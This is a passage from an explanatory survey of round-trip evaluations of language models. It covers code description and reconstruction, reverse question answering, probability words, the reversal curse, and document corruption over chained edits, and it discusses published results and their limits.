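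### Real projects and edits

Because nobody has to write descriptions, the method can use almost any software that has tests. Allamanis and colleagues took 5,961 stretches of code from 58 open-source Python projects. They first discarded any stretch whose deletion didn't change the test results, since even an empty reconstruction would have passed. This removed about 40% of the candidates, which shows how much code a project's tests can miss.

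Scores varied widely by project. Both Gemini models did very well on a collection of textbook algorithms, while jedi, a tool for analysing Python code, had the lowest scores. The average lift was 21.5 points for Gemini Pro and 7.0 for Gemini Nano 2, slightly more than on HumanEval. Of all the projects, the models were most likely to have seen the textbook code in many versions, so familiarity may partly explain the high scores there.

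The team also tested edits. In the forward step, the model saw a piece of code before and after a change and described the change. In the inverse step, it received the old code and the description and had to reproduce the new code exactly. On 1,000 edits, Gemini Pro succeeded 12.9% of the time and Gemini Nano 2 5.2%, and nearly all of this was lift. A measure of textual overlap hardly separated the two models (73.7 against 72.3), because an edit leaves most of the code unchanged.

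These edits came with comments from human reviewers, which Allamanis and colleagues consider too unreliable to use as a standard for judging a model's descriptions. In one case the comment asked the programmer to check whether a program had finished, but the edit replaced "localhost" with a numeric address. Gemini Pro reproduced the code exactly from all three of its own descriptions of that edit. Over the full set, however, it reproduced more edits from the reviewers' comments (19.4%) than from its own descriptions.

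### IdentityChain

Min, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Accuracy*, start from a written specification instead of a program. In their method, IdentityChain, the model writes a program from the specification, describes that program in a new specification, writes a second program from the new specification, and so on:

specification 0 → program 0 → specification 1 → program 1 → specification 2 → …

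The comparison runs neighbouring programs on the same test inputs and checks whether their outputs match, including the full text of any error message. A model is self-consistent on a problem if all its programs behave alike, even if they are all wrong. It is strongly self-consistent if the first program is also correct.

The examiner replaces the function's name with "func" after the first program, so that a model can't ignore a faulty program and base its next description on the name.

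The table shows results for some of the 13 models on 163 Python problems. The last column is the share of correctly solved problems on which the model's behaviour changed at some point in five round trips.

| Model | First program correct (%) | Correct and unchanged after five trips (%) | Solved problems lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.8 | 63.8 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81.0 | 59.5 | 26.5 |
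| GPT-3.5 | 71.8 | 40.5 | 43.6 |
| Code Llama Instruct 13B | 30.7 | 17.8 | 42.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 54.6 | 20.2 | 63.0 |
| StarCoderBase 15B | 27.0 | 8.0 | 70.5 |
| StarChat-Beta | 25.2 | 5.5 | 78.0 |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 solved almost the same share of problems at first, but in the round trip GPT-3.5 lost three times as large a share of the problems it had solved as GPT-4 did. Min and colleagues conclude that self-consistency is distinct from accuracy, and that models that fail to stay self-consistent don't understand the meaning shared by the program and the specification.

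The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is informative, but the losses overstate the problem. The first program is easier to write than the later ones because the original specification comes with a meaningful name and reliable examples. GPT-3.5 may also have lost some problems because it described its programs badly.

Most failures also came on the first trip. Across all 163 problems, whether solved or not, GPT-3.5's programs kept the same behaviour through one trip on 56.4% and through five trips on 50.3%. If each trip had carried the same independent risk of failure, only about 6% would have lasted through all five. Later failures were rarer because the models nearly always gave their single most likely answer. Once a program or description comes back word for word, the chain repeats itself, so later trips often test nothing new.

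*Beyond Accuracy* also checks the method against human judgement. People judged whether each of GPT-3.5's first descriptions matched its program, and their verdicts had a correlation of 0.46 with the share of matching test outputs. That correlation is moderate, though higher than for comparing the text of the two programs (0.29 for exact match). One reason it was not higher may be that the judges rejected any description containing a wrong example, even if the rest was right, while a model could still rebuild the program from such a description.

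Some mistakes recurred in the failed chains. Models overlooked data types, and they described what a program does when a condition holds but not what it does otherwise. They also gave incorrect examples alongside correct descriptions, which suggests that they had trouble working out what the program would return.

### ConsistencyChecker

*ConsistencyChecker* replaces the single chain with a tree. In its translation task, the model translates an English paragraph into French and back, and separately does the same with Spanish and German, which gives three new English versions. The model then repeats the process with each new version. After three rounds there are 27 final versions, and the score is their average similarity to the original paragraph. A second language model, Qwen-2.5-72B, writes the ten starting paragraphs, so that the model under test can't have seen them in training.

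The programming task works the same way, except that the middle step is also code. The model rewrites a solution to a hard problem using a different method, then rewrites it back, and the score comes from comparing the outputs on 20 test inputs.

| Model | Translation | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 98.0 | 76.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 80.3 | 63.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.0 | 71.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 94.7 | 79.9 |
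| Qwen-2.5-32B | 96.4 | 85.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 97.2 | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.9 | 83.5 |

The tree makes it easy to find where a model goes wrong. When Qwen-2.5-7B translated a paragraph about the European Central Bank into French and back, the paragraph shrank from about 290 tokens to about 40. The Spanish and German versions stayed close to the original.

To validate its scores, the paper compares them with results from the 2024 round of WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. It reports correlations above 0.8 for six models on both Czech–Ukrainian and English–Chinese. The Czech–Ukrainian figure depends heavily on Phi-3-Medium, which did far worse than the other models on both measures. Without that model, the published scores' correlation with CometKiwi, one of the competition's automatic quality measures, falls from nearly 1 to about 0.7. On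 English–Chinese, where no model is such an outlier, the correlation with CometKiwi is about 0.9.

Some of the other scores are doubtful measures of translation. Llama-3.1-70B scored lower than Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a model almost fifty times smaller. The test stores each paragraph inside a short Python function, so a model might have lost marks for breaking the function even if it translated well. The choice of starting paragraphs also affects the scores. When the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B wrote them, Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 71.9 to 30.8, well below that of Llama-3.1-8B, which it had previously beaten.

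None of the models in these three studies is current, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the problems with the method are likely to affect tests of newer models too. One such problem appears in ConsistencyChecker's programming results, where Llama-3.1-70B's solutions were closer to the original after three round trips than after two. The paper suggests that the model had corrected bugs from earlier steps.

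### When the inverse step repairs the original

Vallecillos Ruiz, Grishina and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models*, made use of this tendency. They asked models to describe faulty Java functions and then to write new functions from the descriptions. The prompts didn't mention bugs or ask for a repair. For each faulty function, the model wrote five descriptions and two programs from each, and a bug counted as fixed if any of the ten programs passed all the tests.

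With round trips, GPT-4 fixed 100 of 164 bugs in HumanEval-Java, a set of short problems with deliberately added bugs. The researchers read the successful programs and judged that 97 of the bugs had a correct fix. Across four sets of bugs, round trips also fixed 46 that models trained for repair had missed.

These are good results for program repair, but they would be failures in a round-trip test. A faithful description of a faulty program includes the fault, so a faithful reconstruction has the same fault. In one case, StarCoderBase described a faulty function as one that "returns the largest prime factor of the number passed in", which was what the programmer had intended but not what the code did. The forward step gave a wrong description, and the inverse step then produced a correct program from it.

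The same habit inflates scores when the original code is correct. If a description leaves out a detail and the model fills the gap with the usual version, the tests still pass if the original was also the usual version. In the earlier discussion of the pass rate, r was the chance of recovering the original from a wrong forward output. That chance is high for ordinary code.

Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues call their hypothesis regression toward the mean. Models learn to produce common patterns, and earlier research found that common patterns in code are mostly free of bugs. Each translation should therefore make an unusual, faulty program more like a common, correct one. Several results fit this hypothesis. The models most often fixed standard exercises such as the greatest common divisor and the Fibonacci sequence. On bugs from real projects, GPT-4 fixed only 17 of 130 in one set and 7 of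 89 in another.

The middle step also mattered a great deal. When older, specialised models translated the Java code into another programming language and back, none fixed more than 5 of the 164 bugs on average. They tended to carry over the variable names and the logic, including the bug. A model that describes the code in English has to drop most of this detail, which makes it easier to repair the code but also easier to lose part of what it does.

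But the experiment can't show whether the repairs came from a pull towards common code or from the function's name, which the inverse step included. A model could have written the correct function from the name without using the description. Running the inverse step with the name and no description, as in the calculation of lift, would show how many bugs a model can fix from the name alone. The number of distinct attempts also matters. With randomness set to zero, the ten attempts were nearly identical and GPT-3.5 fixed 39 of the 164 bugs, compared with 84 at the highest setting.

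The pull can also introduce errors. One function checked whether round brackets were balanced, but a model described it as handling several kinds of bracket and rebuilt it that way. Another function, smallest_change, counts how many numbers in a list must change for it to read the same in both directions. InCoder, apparently taking "change" to mean money, wrote a program with a variable called "coins". The program compares each number with the one in the mirrored position and adds one to "coins" whenever the first is smaller. Every mismatched pair comes up twice, once in each order, so the program counts each pair once and the answer is always right. A wrong description and a misguided reconstruction therefore passed the test together.

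Incorrect reconstructions could be useful for mutation testing, in which programmers put small faults into a program and count how many of the faulty versions, called mutants, their tests catch. A failed round trip produces a faulty version without anyone having to design the fault. But a good mutant has to be nearly right, and most of the failed programs in the repair experiments passed fewer than 10% of the tests, so almost any set of tests would catch them.

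### What each design can show about understanding

A model can encode or decode a run-length string one symbol at a time without information about what the string is for. To describe a program in 128 characters, it has to select the details that matter, such as the condition that the window must be full. A round trip through English can therefore show whether a model picks out the purpose of a piece of code and the conditions it depends on. Exact inversion doesn't test this, because a correct encoding keeps every detail.

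Exact inversion is a better test of whether a model worked from the input it received, because a random string has no usual version that the model could produce instead. A model that rebuilds a sorting function from the description "sorts the list" has shown that it knows how to sort, but it may not have read the original closely.

When a model's first program is wrong, IdentityChain comes closer to testing whether the model reads code carefully, because the model then has to preserve its own mistake. The published scores imply that GPT-4 kept the same wrong behaviour through five round trips on about 49% of the problems it had failed, compared with 35% for GPT-3.5 and 13% for StarCoderBase 15B. This suggests that GPT-4 often described what its program did rather than what it should have done. But a model may be most likely to repeat mistakes it has already made, so some could have come back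 even from a vague description.

The test would be stricter if the faults came from another source. Suppose an examiner writes a function that counts every vowel except u, hides the function's name, and asks a model to describe it. A model that describes only what the function appears to do will write "counts the vowels", and the rebuilt function will count u as well. To pass, the model has to notice the omission, mention it in the description, and reproduce it in the new code.

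## Can a model recover a question, a fact or a number from its own answer?

Recovery depends on what the forward step loses and what the model learned in training. Strong models from 2025 and 2026 can turn a probability into a word and back with an average error of about five percentage points, and some of that error is unavoidable. Models from 2023 and 2024 often wrote questions that didn't have the intended answer. A model that has learned a fact in one order often can't recall it in the reverse order, and reasoning has only partly overcome this weakness.

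### Writing a question to fit an answer

Many questions share the same answer, so a fair round trip has to start from the answer. The model writes a question that has that answer, then answers its own question in a separate query.

Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Question Answering*, ran this test on 16 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. When they asked GPT-4 for a question whose only possible answer was 488, it wrote "What is the sum of the first eight prime numbers?" and then correctly answered that question with 77.

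The team collected 3,443 pairs of questions and answers. The answers were whole numbers from 100 to 999, numbers with text attached (such as "523 AD"), well-known facts and obscure facts. The team first scored models separately on answering questions and on writing them. With numerical answers, models were much better at answering questions than at writing them. For Llama 3 and Command R, the gap on whole numbers was more than 80 percentage points. With factual answers, models were slightly better at writing questions in 31 of 32 comparisons.

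GPT-4o judged whether each question fitted its answer, and its judgements matched those of human markers 90% of the time. The same pattern appeared in a smaller sample that people marked.

The gap on whole numbers is striking because the task has an easy solution. A model asked for a question whose answer is 488 can write "What is 487 plus 1?" The examiner's questions needed only one operation, such as 118 + 211, but the models could write harder ones and often did.

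### When a model's answer exposes its own bad question

Balepur and colleagues judged the question and the model's answer separately, as well as checking whether the final answer matched the original, so they could tell which step had failed. In the numerical groups, the answering step rarely failed alone. The model usually failed by writing a bad question, which it then either couldn't answer or answered correctly. Claude 3 Opus wrote a bad question and answered it correctly in 33% of cases.

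For example, given the answer "127 countries", Opus wrote a question about how many members of the United Nations have no veto in the Security Council. It then answered that question with 188, which is correct because five of the 193 members have a veto. Opus therefore made the error despite having the knowledge to reject the question.

For whole numbers, a model rated the failed questions as harder on average than the valid ones. The researchers also read samples from three strong models and found that the failed questions often needed several steps. For the answer 749, GPT-4 wrote "the sum of the first 37 natural numbers", which is 703. Valid questions more often needed a single step or a simple fact, such as the number of days in a leap year for 366. For numbers with text attached, failures were more common when the answer was rare in Dolma, a large public collection of training text.

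Models also fell back on familiar questions. Claude 3 Haiku wrote "How many days are there in a year?" for the number 800. Llama 3 70B produced 379 duplicates among its questions for the 900 whole numbers. A question with one correct answer can't fit two numbers, so a repeated question was wrong for at least one of them.

Some of the bad questions had no answer, such as how many British soldiers were killed or wounded at Thermopylae in 480 BCE.

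Balepur and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences is partly to blame, because people may reward a complex reply even when it is wrong, but they didn't test this. When they asked GPT-4 to think step by step, its accuracy at writing numerical questions rose by about 15 points but stayed well below its accuracy at answering. Asking it to check its question, or showing it five examples, didn't close the gap either.

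The standard prompt explains much of the remaining gap, which they suggest may be an inherent flaw in the reasoning of the models of the time. The prompt asked for a question straight away, so a model had to commit to one before working out its answer. Models that reason at length before replying can draft a question, solve it and discard it if the answer doesn't match. GPT-4o was already an exception to the poor results on numbers in 2024, so these scores are probably a poor guide to current models.

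### Turning a number into a word and back

A word such as "likely" covers a range of probabilities, so some error is unavoidable when a model turns a number into a word and back. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, measured this error in 19 models. They gave each model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase for that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. If a model turned 43 into "somewhat unlikely" and then read that phrase as 35, the error would be 8. Each model made 150 round trips, five for each of 30 sampled numbers, 26 of them distinct.

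To see how much error is unavoidable, suppose a model has k words and always reads each one back as the same number. The best arrangement divides the scale into k equal intervals, each 100/k wide, and gives each interval a word that stands for its midpoint. A number in an interval is at most half a width from the midpoint, and on average a quarter of a width. The average error is therefore

¼ × 100/k = 25/k.

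With four words, the midpoints are 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5, and the average error is 6.25. With one word, the model always answers 50 and the average error is 25.

The table shows results for some of the models. Here k is the number of different values a model gave in the second step.

| Model | k | Floor (25/k) | Average error | Error above floor | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 | 2.82 | below 0.0001 |
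| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.78 | 5.02 | 2.24 | below 0.0001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.78 | 6.02 | 3.24 | below 0.0001 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 17 | 1.47 | 7.61 | 6.14 | below 0.0001 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 | 19.44 | below 0.0001 |
| Qwen 14B | 8 | 3.12 | 26.31 | 23.19 | 0.0001 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 | 24.27 | below 0.0001 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 | 23.89 | 0.1024 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.08 | 27.71 | 25.63 | 0.0090 |

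### Why the raw error misleads

A model that answered 50 to every question would be off by 25 on average, and the last four models in the table did worse than that. An error of 27 is still smaller than 33.3, the average difference between two numbers drawn independently from the scale.

Using few distinct values also raises a model's raw error. GPT-5.5 had a lower error than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 was closer to the lowest error possible with the values it used, because it used only nine and used them consistently. More than half of GPT-5.4's error was unavoidable with so few values.

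The p-values come from a permutation test, which checks whether the numbers a model returns depend on the numbers it received. The test randomly re-pairs the returned numbers with the numbers received, then recalculates the average error. Petridis and colleagues did this 5,000 times for each model. The p-value is the share of these random pairings with an average error at least as low as the original pairing's error.

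Suppose a model receives 10, 50 and 90 and returns 20, 50 and 80. Its average error is 6.7. There are six ways to pair the two lists, and only the original pairing has an error that low, so p is 1/6. If the model returns 50 every time, all six pairings have the same error, so p is 1.

This test separates models that have similar errors. GPT-5.4 nano did worse than a constant answer of 50, but its answers clearly depended on its inputs. A model could get this result by sometimes reading the scale backwards. GPT-5.4 nano did that in another part of the study when it had to explain its answer, and once put the probability of "impossible" at 90%. Mistral 7B's answers were indistinguishable from chance. Llama 3 8B was borderline after the team corrected for running 19 tests. The test may also overstate the evidence for borderline models, since repeated trips from the same number aren't independent.

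The distance above the floor is only a rough measure of inconsistency. Petridis and colleagues say that any error above the floor reflects real inconsistency, but they note in their appendix that badly spaced words also add error. A model with five words that always mean 0, 5, 50, 95 and 100 is perfectly consistent if it always chooses the nearest word, but its average error is 10.25, about twice the floor of 5. Inconsistency can also lower the floor, because a model that reads the same phrase as 20 on one occasion and 30 on another adds an extra value to k.

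A model's word choice can vary without making the numbers it recovers much less accurate. Given the same number five times, GPT-5.4 nearly always chose the same phrase, while Gemma 4 8B typically used about three different phrases. Gemma still did better than always guessing the same number would, because different phrases can stand for similar numbers.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model uses these words as people do. When asked directly what "possible" means, the models gave an average of about 51, while people in earlier studies averaged about 37. A model that writes "possible" for 51 and reads it back as 51 passes the round trip, but a human may read it as a much lower number. This is a mild form of the private code described earlier.

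### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that requires "B is A". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. The name always came first in some facts, and the description always came first in others.

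When the description came first in training, the largest GPT-3 model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it produced the right description from the name 50.0% of the time and the right name from the description 0.0% of the time. Given the description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

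The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real people by asking it to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named a parent for 79% of the requests. When they gave it each parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son.

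This is close to a composed round trip, because the parents' names came from GPT-4's own answers. The 33% corresponds to q in the earlier formula, the chance of recovering the original from a correct forward output. This result is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4's training to protect privacy may also have made it less likely to name relatives.

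The failure nearly disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models a statement in one order, along with three worked examples, and asked for it in the other. Models of every size scored between 96% and 100%. They could reverse the relation when it was in the prompt, so the failure is one of recall. Very small or old models are a partial exception. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) found that GPT-2 preferred a wrong name when it had to reverse a father–son relation stated in its prompt.

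*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison with Gemini 1.5 Flash and the invented celebrities. The model reversed the facts almost perfectly when the whole training set was in its prompt, and almost never after fine-tuning on the same text. However, the fine-tuned model reversed some facts when they belonged to a larger body of knowledge. A model that has learned that birds include eagles may also have learned that eagles have wings, which it could also use to conclude that eagles are birds.

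### Why training in one order leaves the other order blank

Most language models learn by predicting the next word from the words before it. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but it doesn't require the model to predict A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training only on forward facts leaves the weights that would store the reverse facts at zero, so the correct answer to a reversed question scores no higher than the wrong answers.

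Training on more facts doesn't solve the problem. *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (He, Wang and Wang, 2024) trained models on 46 million facts from Wikidata, a public database. The models memorised a large share of them but improved little on inverse facts that the training data had left out.

Training on both orders helps. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on the same text reversed, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. Lampinen and colleagues put the facts in a model's prompt, had it write out the reversals and other inferences, and added these to the training data. This raised the fine-tuned model's score to about the level it had reached with the facts in its prompt, but someone has to know in advance which inferences to add.

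Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, went further and trained models of 2 and 7 billion parameters entirely from right to left. They say this naturally resolves the reversal curse, but their only evidence is one example. Given the ending "is the author of Harry Potter", the model supplied "J.K. Rowling", and that fact appears online in both orders. A right-to-left model trained on "A is B" learns to produce A from B, so by the same logic as before, it should have trouble in the other direction, producing B from A. The larger model scored 39% on a set of trivia questions, compared with 57% for a matching left-to-right model.

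### Separate entries for the two directions

Another approach is to blank out words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to restore them. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested two versions of this on the invented celebrities. The training data gave many facts in both orders, but each test fact in only one. BERT, an older model that reads in both directions, reached 86.4% on the reverse questions. Gemma 3 4B, a left-to-right model trained on a blanked copy of each sentence followed by the full sentence, reached 45.0%. Ordinary training gave almost zero.

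The gains depended on making the model predict the missing item. When the researchers never blanked out A, accuracy on "B is A" fell to 0%. The models' internal states for a fact and its reverse were also far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't reliably tell whether a step between states led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact. The models seem to have stored two separate entries instead of one fact that they could read both ways, although a more complicated link between the entries is still possible. A model with separate entries can pass a paired-direction test without inverting anything.

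Diffusion language models fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right, so they might seem immune to this failure. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained one such model, LLaDA-8B, on statements of the form "A's parent is B" and then asked it about the same facts in four ways.

| Question | Direction | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | As in training | 92.0 |
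| Whose child is A? | As in training, with new wording | 24.5 |
| Whose parent is B? | Reversed | 24.9 |
| Who is B's child? | Reversed | 46.7 |

The model did just as badly on "Whose child is A?" as on the reverse questions, although this question runs in the trained direction and only changes the wording. Much of the drop may therefore come from unfamiliar phrasing, though the paper presents the low reverse scores as evidence of the reversal curse. The team's remedy, which included training on some reversed facts, raised the two reverse scores by only one to three points.

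### What reasoning adds

A model that reasons before it answers can sometimes work around the missing entry. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts and then trained it to reason about them, rewarding correct answers. The reasoning training helped a great deal when the model could reach the answer by combining several facts. Unlike the benefit of adding reversed sentences to the training data, the skill also carried over to a set of facts that the reasoning training hadn't covered.

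Reasoning let the model guess and check, but it didn't let the model recall a fact in reverse when there was no other route. Asked who directed a film, the model can think of a name, recall what that person is known for, and try another name if the description doesn't fit. Each check uses the fact in the direction the model was trained on. This raised accuracy well above chance, but the model often made mistakes when checking its guesses, so accuracy stayed well below its level when the facts were in the prompt.

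Guessing and checking is a valid way to compute an inverse, but it gets harder as the number of candidates grows. Because a reasoning model can guess and check, a correct reverse answer doesn't show that it has stored the reverse fact.

### Simple relations between many things

When the facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't have to recall them, but it may still have to combine them. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models about pairs of objects in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, such as which of two events came first or where one city lies relative to another. If a model answers that A came before B and that B came before A, the answers form a loop, and longer loops can include several objects. The inconsistency score estimates the share of answers that would have to change to remove every loop.

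DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.5%, GPT-4o 13.7% and o4-mini 14.7% on dates from ancient history, which the models had to recall. All three were almost perfectly consistent about the positions of American cities. Smaller models did far worse on most of the sets.

The researchers then supplied the facts for an invented map and measured plain error rates. With the coordinates of every object in the prompt, the same three models made no mistakes. When the prompt gave only each object's position relative to the one before it, GPT-4o got about 72% of the answers wrong in each dimension and DeepSeek-R1 about 26%, while o4-mini stayed at 3% or less. When the models had to work out every relationship in a family tree of 11 people from ten given ones, the error rate was 13.7% for GPT-4o, 9.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.0% for o4-mini.

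GPT-4o's 72% is worse than guessing at random between two directions, so some of it may be due to the model misunderstanding the format or to faulty marking. Still, the difference between the results for coordinates and for a chain of relations suggests that combining many steps was much harder than reversing one relation.

### Where the asymmetry comes from

The cause of an asymmetry is clearest when removing the cause also removes the asymmetry. GPT-3's accuracy on the invented celebrities rises from near 0% to near 100% when the fact is in the prompt, so that asymmetry comes from the order of the training data and how models learn from it.

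For probability words, the equivalent change would be a finer vocabulary. It would have to exclude numbers, because a model that could write "a 43% chance" would only have to copy the number back. An experiment could give every model the same list of five words, and then a list of twenty. If the error fell in line with 25/k, where k is the number of words, the coarse vocabulary would be responsible. The small models would probably improve little, since their errors are already many times the minimum their vocabulary allows.

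Neither explanation fits the questions about whole numbers. English can express a valid question for every number from 100 to 999, and the models could do the arithmetic when someone else wrote the question. They went wrong in choosing a question, and more time to reason should help.

The questions about facts may have more in common with the reversal curse. Yin and colleagues observe that text usually names a thing before giving its attributes. A model follows that order when it writes a question about Vincent van Gogh, but has to reverse it to answer "Who painted Starry Night?" With numbers, writing the question is the step that reverses the order. A typical sentence says that Kentucky has 120 counties, so a model writing a question whose answer is "120 counties" has to get from the number to the state. The usual order of text would therefore favour writing questions for names and answering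 questions about numbers, which is what Balepur and colleagues found. They didn't test this explanation, but researchers could by counting how often each fact appears in each order in the training text.

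## What happens when many round trips are chained?

Damage to a document builds up over a chain of round trips, though more slowly than the first trip would suggest, and most of it comes from a few large failures. The main evidence comes from *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, by Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft. They used their DELEGATE-52 benchmark to run relays of ten round trips, each starting from the document the previous trip returned. On a scale where 100 means nothing was lost, GPT-5.4 averaged 94.3 after one round trip and 71.5 after ten.

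### How a relay works

The benchmark has 310 work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and textile patterns. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and five to ten pairs of instructions, one to make an edit and one to undo it. It also contains 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractors, which are related files that none of the edits need.

Let s₀ be the original document and M the model. Round trip number k has two steps:

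tₖ = M(sₖ₋₁, edit k)

sₖ = M(tₖ, undo k)

The score after k round trips is sim(s₀, sₖ), where sim is a parser written for that field. Each step runs in a fresh session, so a model undoing an edit has no memory of having made it. The instructions never mention that the edit will be reversed. *ConsistencyChecker* also chained round trips but repeated the same kind of task at every stage, while a DELEGATE-52 relay goes through all of a document's edits in shuffled order before repeating any.

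Suppose a small charity's ledger has three entries (invented here):

| Date | Item | Category | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Printer paper | Office | 40 |
| 5 March | Train to Leeds | Travel | 62 |
| 9 March | Stamps | Office | 15 |

The forward instruction is to split the ledger into one file per category. A correct model writes an office file with the paper and the stamps, and a travel file with the train ticket. In a new session, the model receives these files and an instruction to merge them in date order, which restores the ledger. If two entries had the same date, the model would also need a record of their original order, which the benchmark requires it to keep.

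Suppose the model leaves out the stamps when it splits the ledger. Nothing in the two files shows that an entry is missing, so even a perfect merge returns only two entries. The next round trip, which might convert the amounts into another currency and back, starts from the two-entry ledger. The parser always compares the result with the original, so the score stays at or below two-thirds unless a later step happens to restore the stamps.

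### Ten round trips lose less than simple compounding predicts

If a model kept the same share of what was left on each trip, one that kept 94.3% on the first would have about 56% (0.943¹⁰) left after ten. All six models in the table did better than this calculation predicts.

| Model | After one round trip | After ten | Predicted by compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
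| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 66.1 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 60.5 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 | 30.8 |

The team's headline figure, that frontier models corrupt 25% of a document on average, is the mean loss of the top three models in this table.

GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% of the score on the first trip, 3.2% of what remained on the fifth, and 0.8% on the tenth. The losses probably shrink partly because edits start to repeat. An environment has about seven edits on average, so the last few trips usually reuse old ones. In a separate experiment on one environment from each of 50 fields, the team had GPT-5.4 repeat a single edit for all ten trips. Its score fell from 94.0 to 87.1, versus 94.7 to 66.9 when the edits varied. The team suggests that a model repeating an edit settles into a stable cycle, and expects relays with ten different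 edits to do more damage than the main experiment found.

Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the losses were already shrinking over the first few trips, when nearly every edit was new. Differences between documents would also slow the average decline. Imagine that half the documents lose nothing on any trip and the other half keep 88.6% each time. The average after one trip is 94.3%, the same as GPT-5.4's. After ten trips it is

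½ × (1 + 0.886¹⁰) ≈ 65%,

compared with 56% if all documents were alike. The fragile documents take most of their damage early, and the robust ones hold up the average. This is an inference from the published averages, which don't show how much each document lost.

Models also repair some of the damage. The falls in GPT-5.4's relays add up to an average of 32.7 points, but its final score is only 28.5 points below 100, so it regained about four points along the way. A model might fix a formatting fault that had stopped the parser from reading part of the document, or correctly guess a detail that an earlier step had lost.

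The decline slowed but didn't stop, even in the longest relays tested. After 50 round trips, GPT-5.4's score had fallen to 58.7. If losses had compounded at a constant rate, it would have been about 5.

### A few large failures do most of the damage

In individual relays, the score usually fell in large drops rather than a little after every edit, a pattern that the average of 71.5 doesn't show. The team counted a critical failure whenever a single round trip lowered the score by at least 10 points. These failures made up about 80% of GPT-5.4's total loss and a larger share for every other model. Between failures, documents often came back almost intact.

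The table covers all 19 models. The last two columns give the average points a relay lost in critical failures and in smaller falls, without subtracting later recovery.

| Model | Relays with a critical failure after one trip (%) | After ten trips (%) | Points lost in critical failures | Points lost in smaller falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5 | 38.1 | 19.2 | 3.0 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 13.7 | 49.7 | 26.6 | 4.3 |
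| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 17.0 | 53.2 | 33.4 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9 | 55.2 | 26.4 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 60.7 | 32.7 | 6.5 |
| Grok 4 | 14.9 | 61.1 | 43.7 | 3.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.5 | 61.3 | 37.3 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.9 | 68.8 | 38.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 | 14.9 | 71.5 | 51.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 23.5 | 77.1 | 56.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 31.1 | 77.8 | 52.9 | 6.4 |
| o1 | 28.7 | 78.0 | 54.9 | 5.9 |
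| o3 | 31.4 | 79.1 | 54.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.3 | 79.5 | 49.8 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5 | 80.6 | 68.4 | 3.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 34.2 | 85.8 | 66.0 | 6.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.1 | 92.9 | 84.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 77.2 | 96.4 | 89.6 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 81.8 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 2.8 |

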